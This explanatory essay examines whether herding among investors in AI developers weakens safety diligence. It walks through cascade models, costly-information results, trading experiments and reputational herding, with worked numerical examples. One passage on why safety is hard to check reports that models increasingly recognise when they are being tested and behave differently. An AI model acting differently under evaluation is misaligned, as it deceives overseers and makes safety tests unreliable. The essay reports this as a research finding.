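# How herding in AI investment affects safety diligence and the race between developers

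## What is herding, and why might it weaken safety checks on AI?

Herding, in finance, means that investors make the same choice because they see others make it, not merely because they share the same information. Economists have built formal models of it since the early 1990s, mostly of stock markets and fund managers. AI investment is a new case, because a great deal of money has gone to few companies. AI took almost two thirds of the world's venture funding (money invested in young private companies) in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) gives a separate count by the accounting firm KPMG, which put all venture funding in that quarter at $170.9 billion, with billions going into a small number of AI deals.

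Stock markets have supplied sums on the same scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. That beat the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX is a rocket company, but it owns xAI. Both xAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models.

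Investors who rely on one another's judgement may stop checking investments for themselves. They may also stop checking the dangers of the technology, and their money may then push developers into a faster and more careless race. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

### Herding and mere agreement

In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) define herding as changing an investment decision because of what other investors do. An investor herds if she planned to stay out but buys because others are buying, or if she planned to buy but backs out because others did. There can be sensible reasons for this. Other investors may know something that their purchases reveal, and a manager who invests other people's money may earn more by investing as competitors do. Some people also like to conform.

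In their example, 100 investors are considering an emerging market. Twenty think it is worth entering and eighty do not, but nobody knows what the others think. If they pooled their opinions, they would stay out. Instead they decide at different times, and the first few happen to be optimists. Some pessimists see the purchases, change their minds and buy too, and in the end most of the hundred may own something that most of them had judged a bad idea. Economists call it an information cascade when each person in such a sequence rationally copies the earlier choices, whatever their own evidence suggests.

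In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) review three decades of research on herding. They conclude that watching others can combine scattered information efficiently, but can also stop people from learning altogether.

Investors who make the same trade because they read the same news are not herding. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding". For example, when interest rates rise suddenly, many funds sell shares at once because of the rise, without needing to look at what other funds are doing. The same can happen with AI companies. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up by nearly half in three months, though the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought even that growth disappointing. (An S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before it sells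 shares to the public.) A hundred funds could buy because of that revenue figure without any of them copying another.

Investors who imitate each other look much the same from outside as investors who react independently to the same information. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticised earlier statistical work for treating clustered trades as herd behaviour. Bikhchandani and Sharma think it may be impossible to separate the two in practice, though researchers can at least remove the effect of public news and see whether any clustering remains. AI's share of venture funding therefore measures how concentrated investment is, but not how much of that concentration comes from imitation.

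### What an investor could check

Investors normally examine what they are about to buy, a process called due diligence. Most of it is financial, covering revenue, market size, contracts and control of the company. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, published a typical example before Anthropic's listing. Its analysts planned to lower one score if the filing lacked a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. They gave governance 8.0, but expected that score to end up between 5.5 and 8.5 once the filing resolved unknowns such as whether the founders would keep control. They considered these issues because of their possible effect on the share price.

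In safety diligence, an investor checks for itself, before or after investing, whether a company's technology could cause serious harm and how the company controls that risk. The investor might ask which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, who can stop a release, and what happened the last time a test went badly.

A developer's own safety testing is separate from an investor's diligence, although it supplies much of the evidence the investor examines. Many developers now publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards each one triggers. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare for governments. A fund that only reads the framework learns what the developer promises. It begins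 to check those promises when it asks for the test records or hires a specialist to repeat some of the tests.

An independent risk assessment is a judgement of risk based on evidence the assessor has gathered, rather than on inferences from what others did. Investors, regulators and outside evaluators can all make one. An investor who asks about safety does not necessarily do so. For example, a partner who asks only whether a respected fund has already looked into the matter is still relying on that fund.

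### Who funds AI developers

What an investor can check depends a good deal on what kind of investor it is. The table shows what the main kinds can usually check, but contracts differ and outsiders rarely see them.

| Funder | What it can learn about safety | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Venture funds | What the developer shows them in private. The lead investor, who negotiates the round, does most of the checking, and the others often rely on it | The terms of the round and sometimes a board seat; less when many funds compete for a place |
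| Cloud and chip companies | How the developer uses their machines, and sometimes its models at an early stage | The supply of computing, without which the developer cannot work |
| Sovereign funds, which invest a state's money | Much the same papers as other large participants in a round | The terms, if the cheque is large enough |
| Lenders | Mostly facts that bear on repayment | Conditions in the loan contract |
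| Public shareholders | The prospectus and later public filings | Votes, which founders' special shares may outweigh, and the choice to sell |

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first edition of the same assessment, describes the usual bargain, in which a start-up gives a larger company access to its innovations in return for computing infrastructure. Anthropic relied on Google and Amazon in this way before its listing, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*. A cloud partner may see more of the technology than any venture fund. But it also earns money when the developer buys more computing, and Google builds competing models, so it is hard to say how much such a partner would gain from asking awkward questions about safety.

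Public shareholders are given the most to read about a company's risks, but they perhaps have the least say in its decisions. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its listing for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The risk section of its filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing by Meta, the owner of Facebook (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In that section, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

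A buyer can learn from such a warning that a harm is possible, but can't judge how likely it is or whether the company's precautions work. After a close reading, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, legally obliged to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can also keep running the company more or less indefinitely through a special class of share. That arrangement protects safety spending from impatient shareholders, but it also protects the founders from shareholders who think they spend too little on safety.

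### Why safety is awkward to check

Even an investor with full access would find safety harder to examine than sales. Nobody can yet confirm an estimate of the chance that a model will contribute to a disaster the way an auditor can confirm a revenue figure. Severe accidents may be rare, which leaves few past cases to estimate from, and testing only partly fills the gap. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. They cite a medical study in which models with strong scores on standard tests still produced unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. They also caution that failing to find flaws is weak evidence that the risk is low. Developers also know things that outsiders do not, such as which safety problems came up during development and how their most capable internal systems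 perform.

Investors also have less reason to pay for safety checks when the harm falls on other people. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images of a real person, the victim suffers harm that never appears in the developer's accounts. Economists call this an externality.

Suppose a developer runs a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that would cost the company $50 billion and everyone else $450 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion. The company bears $500 million of that, and an investor with 2% of the shares bears $10 million of the company's part. Now suppose the investor could pay $20 million for an inspection that would lead the company to halve the chance of an accident. The inspection would be worth $2.5 billion to everyone together but only $5 million to the investor, who would lose $15 million by paying for it. The other shareholders would get their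 part of the benefit free. The investor therefore has good reason to skip the inspection even without herding, so weak checking is not by itself a sign of imitation.

The example leaves out some ways a company can suffer from the harm it causes. Bengio notes that releasing a risky model can damage users' trust and the company's reputation, and that avoiding this damage might be a stronger incentive in the long run than short-term competition. Courts may also make developers pay for harm, although Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI.

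Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that the filing covers AI's risks only where they could hurt Anthropic. It lists catastrophe, job losses and rogue AI agents as risks to the company, but leaves out the harm to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a public risk statement, to cover that harm. The same criticism would apply to almost any company's prospectus, since a prospectus is meant to tell buyers what they could lose. Still, an investor can study the filing carefully and learn little about the harm to outsiders.

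### The four links

The argument that herding makes AI less safe joins four claims, any of which can fail while the others hold.

1. Investors imitate one another. Evidence for this would be funds that change their decision on learning who else has invested, while the public facts about the developer stay the same. If growth in revenue and in the abilities of the models explains who invests and when, there is no need to suppose imitation.

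2. Imitation reduces checking. Shorter examinations in crowded rounds would support this, as would followers who cannot say what the lead investor looked at. It would fail if the lead investor checks thoroughly and passes the findings on, because twenty funds that share one good inspection may know more than twenty funds that each make a poor one.

3. Safety checks are among those that investors drop. This requires that investors check safety when they are not in a herd. If they examine it as little in quiet markets as in hot ones, herding has taken nothing away, and the explanation lies in the incentives just described.

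4. The resulting money makes developers race harder and take less care. Formal models of technology races give reasons to expect this under some conditions. Support would come from developers that cut testing time or loosen their safeguards as funding rises. Money can also pay for safety staff and longer tests, and if those grew along with the funding, the claim would be in trouble.

The fourth claim does not depend on the other three. A large inflow of money might speed up the race even if every investor had studied the evidence alone and reached the same favourable view. A remedy would then have to address the amount of money or the behaviour of developers, and getting investors to think more independently would not help much.

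A rival hypothesis is that imitation could strengthen safety checks. If a respected lead investor insisted on outside safety tests, other investors might too, and developers might copy one another's precautions to avoid looking careless. The spread of safety frameworks to twelve companies is consistent with this, but confirming it would require evidence that practices pass from one company or investor to the next and that the copies work as well as the original. Both hypotheses could be partly right, since investors might drop the costly checks and copy the ones that are easy to display.

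There is little direct evidence on much of this. In January 2025 Bengio described direct studies of safety investment in the AI market as "currently lacking", and relied instead on economic theory and examples from other industries, such as early commercial airlines that sometimes cut corners on safety when profit margins were thin. The 2026 edition's discussion of competition between developers does not repeat the remark, but it describes no such studies either. Bengio and colleagues write that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures and that there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. Both passages concern what developers do about safety, and neither addresses what investors examine before they invest.

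## How can well-informed investors all ignore what they know?

In the emerging-market example, most of the hundred investors could end up with an investment that most of them had judged a bad idea. Two papers from 1992, one by Abhijit Banerjee and one by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, show how this can happen to well-informed people. In both models, people choose one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not the evidence behind those choices. They reason correctly about what they see, and none of them is worried about their career.

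### Two matching choices are enough

Suppose a company is equally likely to be sound or unsound. "Sound" could mean that the company will make money, or that its controls on a dangerous technology work. Each investor has a private signal, a piece of evidence that the others cannot see directly. The signals are independent, and each is right 70% of the time. A right decision means investing in a sound company or staying out of an unsound one, and all investors gain equally from deciding correctly. Assume for now that signals are free.

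Ann decides first. She has only her own signal, so she invests if it is good and stays out if it is bad. If she invests, Bob can infer that her signal was good. He then invests if his signal is good too. If his is bad, the two signals cancel out, the odds return to even, and he tosses a coin.

Carol sees that Ann and Bob both invested. Ann certainly had a good signal. Bob probably did, though he may have had a bad one and tossed a coin. If the company is sound, the chance that both invest is 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%, where 0.85 is Bob's 70% chance of a good signal plus half of his 30% chance of a bad one. If the company is unsound, the chance is 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. So before looking at her own signal, Carol puts the chance that the company is sound at 59.5 / (59.5 + 19.5), or about 75%. A bad signal would lower that only to 57%, so she invests whatever her signal is.

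Dan, who comes next, can work out that Carol would have bought either way, so he learns nothing from her purchase. He is in the same position she was in, so he buys too, as does everyone after him. The hundredth investor sees ninety-nine purchases, but they contain no more evidence than the first two. If Ann and Bob had both stayed out, everyone after them would have stayed out for the same reason.

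If Ann and Bob choose differently, their choices cancel out and Carol starts afresh, as if she were first. The investors can therefore be taken in pairs. Write p for the accuracy of a signal. The chance that both members of a pair choose wrongly is (1−p)(2−p)/2, and the chance that both choose rightly is p(1+p)/2. Any other pair leaves things as they were. The long-run chance of a wrong cascade is the first of these expressions divided by the sum of the two:

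(1−p)(2−p) / [2(1−p+p²)]

With p at 0.7, this comes to 0.39/1.58, or about 25%. Cascades also start quickly, with a 79% chance that one has begun after two investors and a 96% chance after four.

A single investor acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a crowd of any size does only five percentage points better. If nine investors shared their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 10% of the time. Twenty-five would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that a cascade of this kind always yields less than half the improvement that sharing all signals would bring. At 70% accuracy, it yields about 18%.

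The 25% figure assumes that investors break ties by tossing a coin. If Bob always trusted his own signal in a tie, Carol could infer it from his choice, and if everyone in his position did the same, the figure would fall to about 15.5%. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a little overconfidence in one investor can therefore help everyone who comes later.

However, a first investor who is only slightly better informed can do harm. Suppose Ann's signal is right 72% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Bob no longer faces a tie when his signal contradicts hers, because hers is better. He copies her, so does everyone else, and the group is wrong 28% of the time instead of 25%. The lead investor in a funding round is in a similar position to Ann. In this example, the group gains from deferring to her at once only if she is right more than about 75% of the time. If she is right 95% of the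 time, copying her works very well. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the quality of the lead investor's check, which the followers may know little about.

Investors who follow others may not know what the earlier investors checked. If Ann invests in an AI company, Bob can't tell from her purchase whether she studied the company's safety tests or only its revenue. If she looked only at revenue and Bob takes her purchase as reassurance about safety, he is relying on a check that she never made.

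Banerjee's model has many possible choices instead of two. As Bikhchandani and colleagues describe it, one point on a line is correct, and even a neighbouring point earns nothing. Some people have no signal. Others have a signal that is either exactly right or worthless, and they can't tell which. Copying an earlier person's choice exactly makes sense because it has a real chance of being right, while a point just beside it has almost none. Early mistakes can again become permanent. The model is perhaps closer to picking the one start-up that will dominate a market than to judging whether a particular company is sound.

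### When checking costs money

Investors have to pay for evidence. Suppose a right decision is worth $10 million more than a wrong one, and a signal costs $200,000. The signal raises Ann's chance of being right from 50%, when she is guessing, to 70%. That increase is worth 20% of $10 million, or $2 million, so she buys the signal.

Bob can be right 70% of the time by copying Ann. If he buys a signal too, there is a 58% chance that it agrees with hers, in which case he does what he would have done anyway. There is a 42% chance that it disagrees, in which case the two choices are equally likely to be right. Overall he would still be right 70% of the time, so he wouldn't buy the signal even for a dollar.

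Carol knows that Bob had no reason to check, so she infers only one signal from the two purchases she sees. That puts her in Bob's position, and she doesn't check either. Only Ann ever pays for evidence, and the chance of error stays at 30% however many investors follow. When signals were free, Bob's evidence was just as useless to him, but he had it anyway and sometimes acted on it, so Carol could learn from his choice. Even a trivial fee stops Bob from getting the evidence, and Carol loses that benefit.

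Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, had people play this game with a small fee for each signal. The prediction that only the first player would buy a signal did poorly, because later players bought signals too. Kübler and Weizsäcker estimated that players followed only short chains of reasoning about what others had inferred. Purchases did become rarer as a run of matching choices grew longer. These results are a reason not to expect exactly one check per funding round, but they give some support to the weaker claim that people check less when everyone before them agrees.

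The two-signal example is a special case of a general result in *Herding with costly information* (Ali, 2018). In that paper's model, people can choose among many kinds of check, and each check can cost some people more than others. They buy information only if it could change what they do. When the choice is a plain yes or no, a group is sure to end up with the right answer only if, however confident it has become, some people can still get, at almost no cost, evidence strong enough to overturn the consensus.

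The condition is milder if people can vary their choice finely. Weak evidence is then enough if some people can get it almost free, because they adjust their choices slightly in response and others can see the adjustment. Even if an investor can otherwise choose the size of a cheque, a place in a funding round with a minimum cheque looks rather like a yes-or-no choice. Ali notes that choices which come in lumps with fixed costs can behave this way.

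A fund with nobody to copy might skip a safety inspection because of the externality or, by Ali's principle, because it would invest regardless of what the inspection found.

### Why a cascade is easy to break

In the version with free signals, Carol thought the company had a 75% chance of being sound, and the public evidence never gets stronger than that. Suppose a newspaper publishes bad news about the company after a hundred purchases, and the news is exactly as reliable as one investor's signal. Confidence falls from 75% to 57%. The next investor to receive a bad signal of her own puts the chance at 36% and stays out, so investors are using their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile when a single public signal of this quality could break it.

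In the version with costly signals, the same news lowers confidence from 70% to 50%. A check is then worth $2 million again, and the next investor buys one.

Sometimes the mere possibility that circumstances have changed is enough to stop people following the crowd. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with a 5% chance that the right choice has switched just before the 101st person decides. That person relies on her own information again, and the crowd has an over 9% chance of eventually reversing itself, so opinion changes more often than the facts do. An AI developer's condition can change in this way because the controls that suited one model may be inadequate for the next.

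Cascades are fragile, so if modest news sends investors rushing out, a cascade is a plausible explanation for the herding. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with models in which the group punishes dissenters, where behaviour is much more stable. If investors stay put through a lot of bad news, career motives may explain the herd better than inference from other investors' choices. Fragility offers limited reassurance about safety, because the first strong public evidence that a company's controls don't work may be an accident.

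### What moving prices change

So far the price of investing has stayed the same however many people have bought. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky objected in 1998 that market prices move, which keeps private evidence valuable. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, sets out a version of Avery and Zemsky's model that fits the same example. A share will turn out to be worth 100 if the company is sound and 0 if it is not. A dealer sets the price at the share's expected value, given all the trades so far. Signals are still right 70% of the time, and traders may sell as well as buy.

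The table gives the price after different numbers of purchases. The last column is the average profit per share from getting a signal and trading on it, ignoring the signal's cost and the dealer's margin.

| Purchases minus sales so far | Price | Expected value with a good signal | Expected value with a bad signal | Average profit from a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| 1 | 70 | 84.5 | 50 | 16.8 |
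| 2 | 84.5 | 92.7 | 70 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 92.7 | 96.7 | 84.5 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 96.7 | 98.6 | 92.7 | 2.5 |

Carol arrives after two purchases, when the price is 84.5. She buys if her signal is good, because she then thinks the share is worth 92.7, and sells if it is bad, because she then thinks it is worth 70. The price always lies between the two values, so her trade reveals her signal and no cascade can start.

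This works only if the dealer can interpret the trades as well as the traders can. Hansen and Lee describe another version in which the dealer thinks there is only a 15% chance that anything has happened to the company, while traders who have received a signal know that something has. The dealer therefore raises the price too slowly. In one of their runs, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. The share was then worth 96 to a trader with a good signal and 83 to a trader with a bad one, so both should have bought. This kind of herding is temporary because the price eventually catches up.

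Costs weaken the objection as well. The values in the last column of the table shrink as the price approaches 100 or zero. *Informational and Allocative Efficiency in Financial Markets with Costly Information* (Nikandrova, 2014) shows that when every signal has a fixed cost, traders stop buying signals once the price is close enough to either extreme. Trades then carry no information, and the price can stay far from the true value. If a signal cost 4 in the table's example, traders would stop checking at a price of 96.7 or 3.3, with about a 3% chance that they had stopped at the wrong end. That error matters, but it is much smaller than the 30% error with a fixed price.

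Ali is more hopeful about markets because he assumes that some traders can get information almost for free. Because prices move, even weak evidence is then worth using, and prices eventually reflect the truth.

Most AI developers have been financed through private rounds, in which the lead investor and the company usually agree on one price and other investors take it or leave it. This is close to the fixed-price case, where, as Hansen and Lee note, following the others becomes the best choice once the numbers of buyers and sellers differ by two. The price can jump between rounds, so an investor who arrives a year late pays a price that reflects earlier investors' enthusiasm. But because the price is revised only every few months, sceptics have far fewer chances to influence it than they would with continuous trading.

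Sceptics also have trouble profiting from bad news. On a stock exchange they can sell short, by selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. In a private round they can normally only decline. Half of the profit in the last column of the table comes from selling after a bad signal, so without short selling a check is worth half as much. Refusals are also harder to see than investments. If ten funds quietly decline to invest in a company and two others then invest, the next fund may see only the two investments. A careful fund would allow for this, but it would have to guess how many others had declined.

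The price objection applies more fully to Anthropic and SpaceX, whose shares are now listed, than to developers that still raise money privately. Even for listed companies, a changing share price gives traders little reason to look for harm that falls only on outsiders.

### How people behave in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can distinguish copying from a shared reaction to the same news, because the experimenter knows what evidence each person received. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) describes an early test. Participants earned money for correctly guessing which of two urns was being used. Each saw a private draw from that urn, and they announced their guesses in turn. When the early announcements matched, cascades formed in most cases, as the theory predicts.

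Later work found that people copy less readily than the theory requires. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments. The average player abandoned her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, whereas a perfectly rational player would do so as soon as it was more likely to be wrong than right. When following the others would have paid better, most players failed to do it.

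In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on that paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argued that Weizsäcker had exaggerated the bias by estimating the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the players knew the true figure. Using the true figures and a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, they found the same bias in a milder form. Players followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. The average player gave up her own signal when it had a 61% chance of being wrong.

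If Carol has a bad signal, there is only a 57% chance that it is misleading, so by either figure a typical participant in her place would stick with it. Dan would then learn something new from her choice. Actual cascades probably start later than the model implies and rest on more evidence.

Professional investors may differ from the students in most such experiments. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite one study in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices against their own signals. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran the most relevant test of the price objection. In 2009 they recruited 32 people from financial institutions in London and had them trade in groups of eight while the price moved. Before each trade, every participant stated what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. Anyone who gave the same answer to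 both was ignoring the signal.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), a later version of Hansen and Lee's study, reports that in the version of the experiment where nobody should ever ignore a signal, the professionals used theirs exactly as the theory prescribes in 46% of decisions. They traded with the majority regardless of their signal in 5%, traded against the majority regardless of their signal in 9%, and made no trade under either signal in 12%. In the version with the slow dealer, herding would have been profitable in about 40% of decisions, but they herded in about 6%.

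These results support Avery and Zemsky. When prices move, professionals seldom copy one another just because of the information in the trades, and they pass up profitable chances to do so. Heavy herding in listed AI shares would be hard to explain by this mechanism alone. The experiment is weaker evidence about private rounds, where the price doesn't move.

### When the investors are machines, or share one

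Hansen and Lee repeated the London experiment with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon in place of the professionals. The models used their signals as the theory prescribes in 61% of decisions in the first version and 97% in the second, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The models never herded in either version.

This was not because they understood the game better. In the run where the price was 62, one model valued the share at 70 or 30 from its signal alone and ignored the four purchases before it. On a bad signal, it would therefore have sold a share worth 83. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would pay, they herded in 47% of decisions. The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. When red stood for good news and green for bad, they traded the wrong way on both signals in a quarter of decisions. The finding is best read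 as a fact about those models, which are now old, with those instructions.

A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues had 13 language models recommend songs from a list of 48, using only titles and lyrics. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents chose independently. Sixteen other groups of 720 agents each saw how many recommendations each song had already received, and in half of those groups the most popular songs also came first on the list.

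The counts moved the agents' recommendations away from their independent choices. When the list was in random order, the gap was on average about nine times as large as in an earlier experiment with people. When popular songs came first, it was about four times as large. In the human experiment, later choices moved back towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 groups, but the language models' choices did not reliably do so. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first.

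The songs had no price and no objectively right answer, and nobody was told how accurate anyone's judgement was, so a conflict with Hansen and Lee's result is not surprising. The people could also hear the music they downloaded, so the comparison with them is rough. Neither study shows how an AI system would behave when a fund asks it to examine a developer.

Greater capability may not reliably protect against herding either. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, describes chains of AI agents that assess applications one after another. Small models agreed with each other about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. Large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none, so the first agent's decision passed down the chain. When an early agent wrote something like "slightly elevated but acceptable", later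 agents treated it as a warning and refused 23% more often than when the same data came in neutral language. A fund that used several agents to review one another's diligence could end up with reviews that only repeat the first agent's opinion.

Investors can also stop using their own evidence because they all consult the same AI adviser. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared AI signal to the 1992 model. If the AI is at least as accurate as a person's own evidence, the first person follows it regardless of her own evidence. The next person then learns nothing from her choice, and everyone follows the AI from the start.

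The arithmetic is the same as for the slightly better lead investor. An adviser that is right 72% of the time is more accurate than any single investor in the worked example, but if they all follow it, the group is wrong 28% of the time, compared with 25% without it. An adviser that is right 90% of the time would make the group much more accurate, but nobody would be left to catch its mistakes.

This can happen even when only some investors use the adviser. In Wang (2026), *AI in Information Cascades*, analysts decide in turn whether to recommend a share, and only some of them see the AI's signal. Because those analysts sometimes go against the majority, the others eventually work out what the signal is. If the other analysts' evidence is right 70% of the time and the AI is right more than 84.5% of the time, they all then follow the AI's signal, so the chance of a wrong cascade equals the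 AI's error rate, whether one analyst in ten uses it or nine in ten.

Below that threshold, some independent evidence still reaches the group after the AI's signal comes out. A more accurate AI can therefore make the group more likely to be wrong. In Wang's example, where a tenth of the analysts use the AI, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps by almost four percentage points as the AI's accuracy passes 84.5%. The AI's accuracy then has to rise by about four more points to make up the loss.

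Lu and colleagues compared their model with an experiment in which people judged whether news stories were true. The AI was more accurate than people were, but the average person gave it less weight than her own impression, and about as much weight as the judgements of three to six other people. A minority trusted the AI enough to follow it immediately. Investors with money at stake might rely on an adviser more or less than the participants did, and neither paper measured how many funds share an adviser.

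## Why would an investor with doubts follow the others anyway?

In the cascade example, Carol copied Ann and Bob because their choices convinced her that the company was probably sound. Other investors follow without being convinced. A fund manager may expect a deal to lose money, even after allowing for what other investors seem to know, and still sign because her career, her pay or the structure of the deal favours signing.

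### Being wrong alone

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) gave the standard account of reputational herding, in which managers follow others because being wrong alone damages a career more than being wrong along with others. In its model, two managers choose one after the other, and employers then judge each manager's ability from both choices and the result. At the start, nobody, including the managers themselves, knows whether either manager is any good.

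The account assumes that good managers all see part of the same truth while poor managers see unrelated noise, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) summarises in *Reputational Herding*. For example, two good managers who study the same start-up will both notice its strong contracts, and if they invest, an export ban that neither could have foreseen may ruin both investments. Poor managers reach their conclusions more or less at random, so their mistakes coincide less often. An employer can therefore blame bad luck when two managers make the same mistake, but has less reason to do so when one manager is wrong alone.

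Suppose half of all managers are good. A good manager's evidence is right 80% of the time, a poor manager's 50%, and two good managers always receive the same evidence. Felix has favorable evidence about an AI company and invests. Erin chooses next, and her evidence is unfavorable. The table gives the probability an employer would assign to Erin being a good manager if he assumed that her choice reflected her evidence.

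| Erin's choice | If the company succeeds | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invests, like Felix | 65% | 46% |
| Stays out | 13% | 53% |

If Erin and Felix fail together, her rating drops only from 50% to 46%. If she misses a success that Felix caught, it drops to 13%. Even if she is right and he is wrong, it rises only to 53%, because they can't both be good investors if they disagree.

Now suppose the deal will either earn $60 million or lose $100 million, and that success and failure seemed equally likely before anyone looked. Felix has good evidence, so he puts the chance of success at 65% and expects a profit of $4 million. Erin is in the same position as Bob with a bad signal. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so she puts the chance at 50% and expects a loss of $20 million. If she stays out, her rating will average 33%. If she invests, her rating stays at 50%, because an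 employer who realises that anyone in her place would have invested learns nothing about her. She therefore invests to protect her rating, and her clients bear the expected loss.

Like the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model, Erin cares only about her reputation. A manager with a lot of her own money in the fund would care about the $20 million too.

Shared mistakes strengthen this motive, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that reputational herding usually arises without them. Suppose good managers' errors are unrelated, and everyone starts out thinking the company has a 60% chance of success. Felix's evidence and Erin's again cancel out, so Erin is back at 60%. Investing is now more likely to prove right than declining, and employers reward managers for being right. But at those odds the deal still loses $4 million on average, because a failure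 costs more than a success earns. Investing can still help Erin's reputation, which depends on how often she is right and not on how much her clients lose when she is wrong.

Pay can have a similar effect. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe models in which a manager's pay falls when she does worse than a benchmark, such as a group of competing investors. She then invests more like them than she would with her own money. Such a contract may be sensible for an employer, since it encourages managers to work hard and discourages incompetent ones from applying. But if Erin's bonus depends only on how she does compared with Felix, a loss they both suffer doesn't reduce it.

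Some managers have reason not to follow the herd. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider managers with private information about their own ability. When half of all managers are good and the good ones see the same evidence, a manager breaks from the herd if she has reason to believe her chance of being good is above two thirds. Some weaker managers then also contradict their predecessors to look confident, which wastes information just as herding does. Under some conditions in the model from *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009), fund managers with good reputations pay for their own research and those with poor reputations copy.

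Venture investors also say they value independence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people at venture firms that use AI heavily. They concluded that conviction, including a willingness to bear the reputational consequences of a decision, would help firms stand out as their software became more alike. A fund known for backing unpopular companies may therefore lose less by being wrong alone than Erin would.

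Reputational herding differs from a cascade in what the follower believes. Carol believes the company is probably sound, whereas Erin expects to lose money. Anonymous forecasts could reveal the difference, as could comparing what managers buy for clients with what they buy for themselves. Bikhchandani and Sharma note that researchers seldom have data on investors' private expectations, and that the causes of herding are hard to tell apart without it.

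In a January 2018 survey, almost 70% of fund managers expected stock markets to peak that year, yet they were taking more risk than usual, according to The Irish Times' *Stock markets, career risk and the safety of the herd*. Career worries could explain this, but so could a plan to sell before everyone else. The investor James Montier called that plan "simply impossible" for fund managers as a group, but Financial Advisor's *Herds and Bubbles* describes hedge funds that bought overvalued technology shares in the late 1990s and sold them before prices fell. An investor in a private AI developer usually can't sell that quickly, so this motive probably matters more for listed shares.

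Bad news can also help distinguish the two kinds of herd. Carol stays out once failure looks more likely than success. In the example with shared mistakes, Erin would have to be about 92% sure of failure before staying out alone became the better choice for her. However, Bikhchandani and Sharma call reputational herds fragile too, because they rest on little evidence. If Felix pulled out, Erin could leave with him and would no longer be alone. A herd that ignores bad news about a company but breaks up when one respected fund leaves therefore looks more like reputational herding than a cascade.

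### Studying what everyone else studies

In 1992 Scharfstein and Stein, with Kenneth Froot, described investigative herding, in which investors do plenty of research but all study the same things. A trader who must sell soon profits from a discovery only if the price moves before she sells, and the price is more likely to move if other traders make the same discovery and act on it. She therefore does best to research what they are researching. A trader who can wait until the facts become public has the opposite incentive, because a fact that nobody else has found is not yet in the price.

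Suppose an analyst has time to study one question about a listed AI company. Research on revenue would uncover a fact worth $20 a share, and research on the company's safety controls would uncover one worth $30 a share. Many other funds are studying revenue, so there is a 90% chance the price will reflect the revenue fact within a year. Nobody else is studying safety, so there is only a 10% chance the price will reflect the safety fact in that time. If the analyst's employer judges her after a year, research on revenue is worth $18 a share to her on average, and research on safety is worth $3. If she could wait until the price reflected both facts, she would choose safety.

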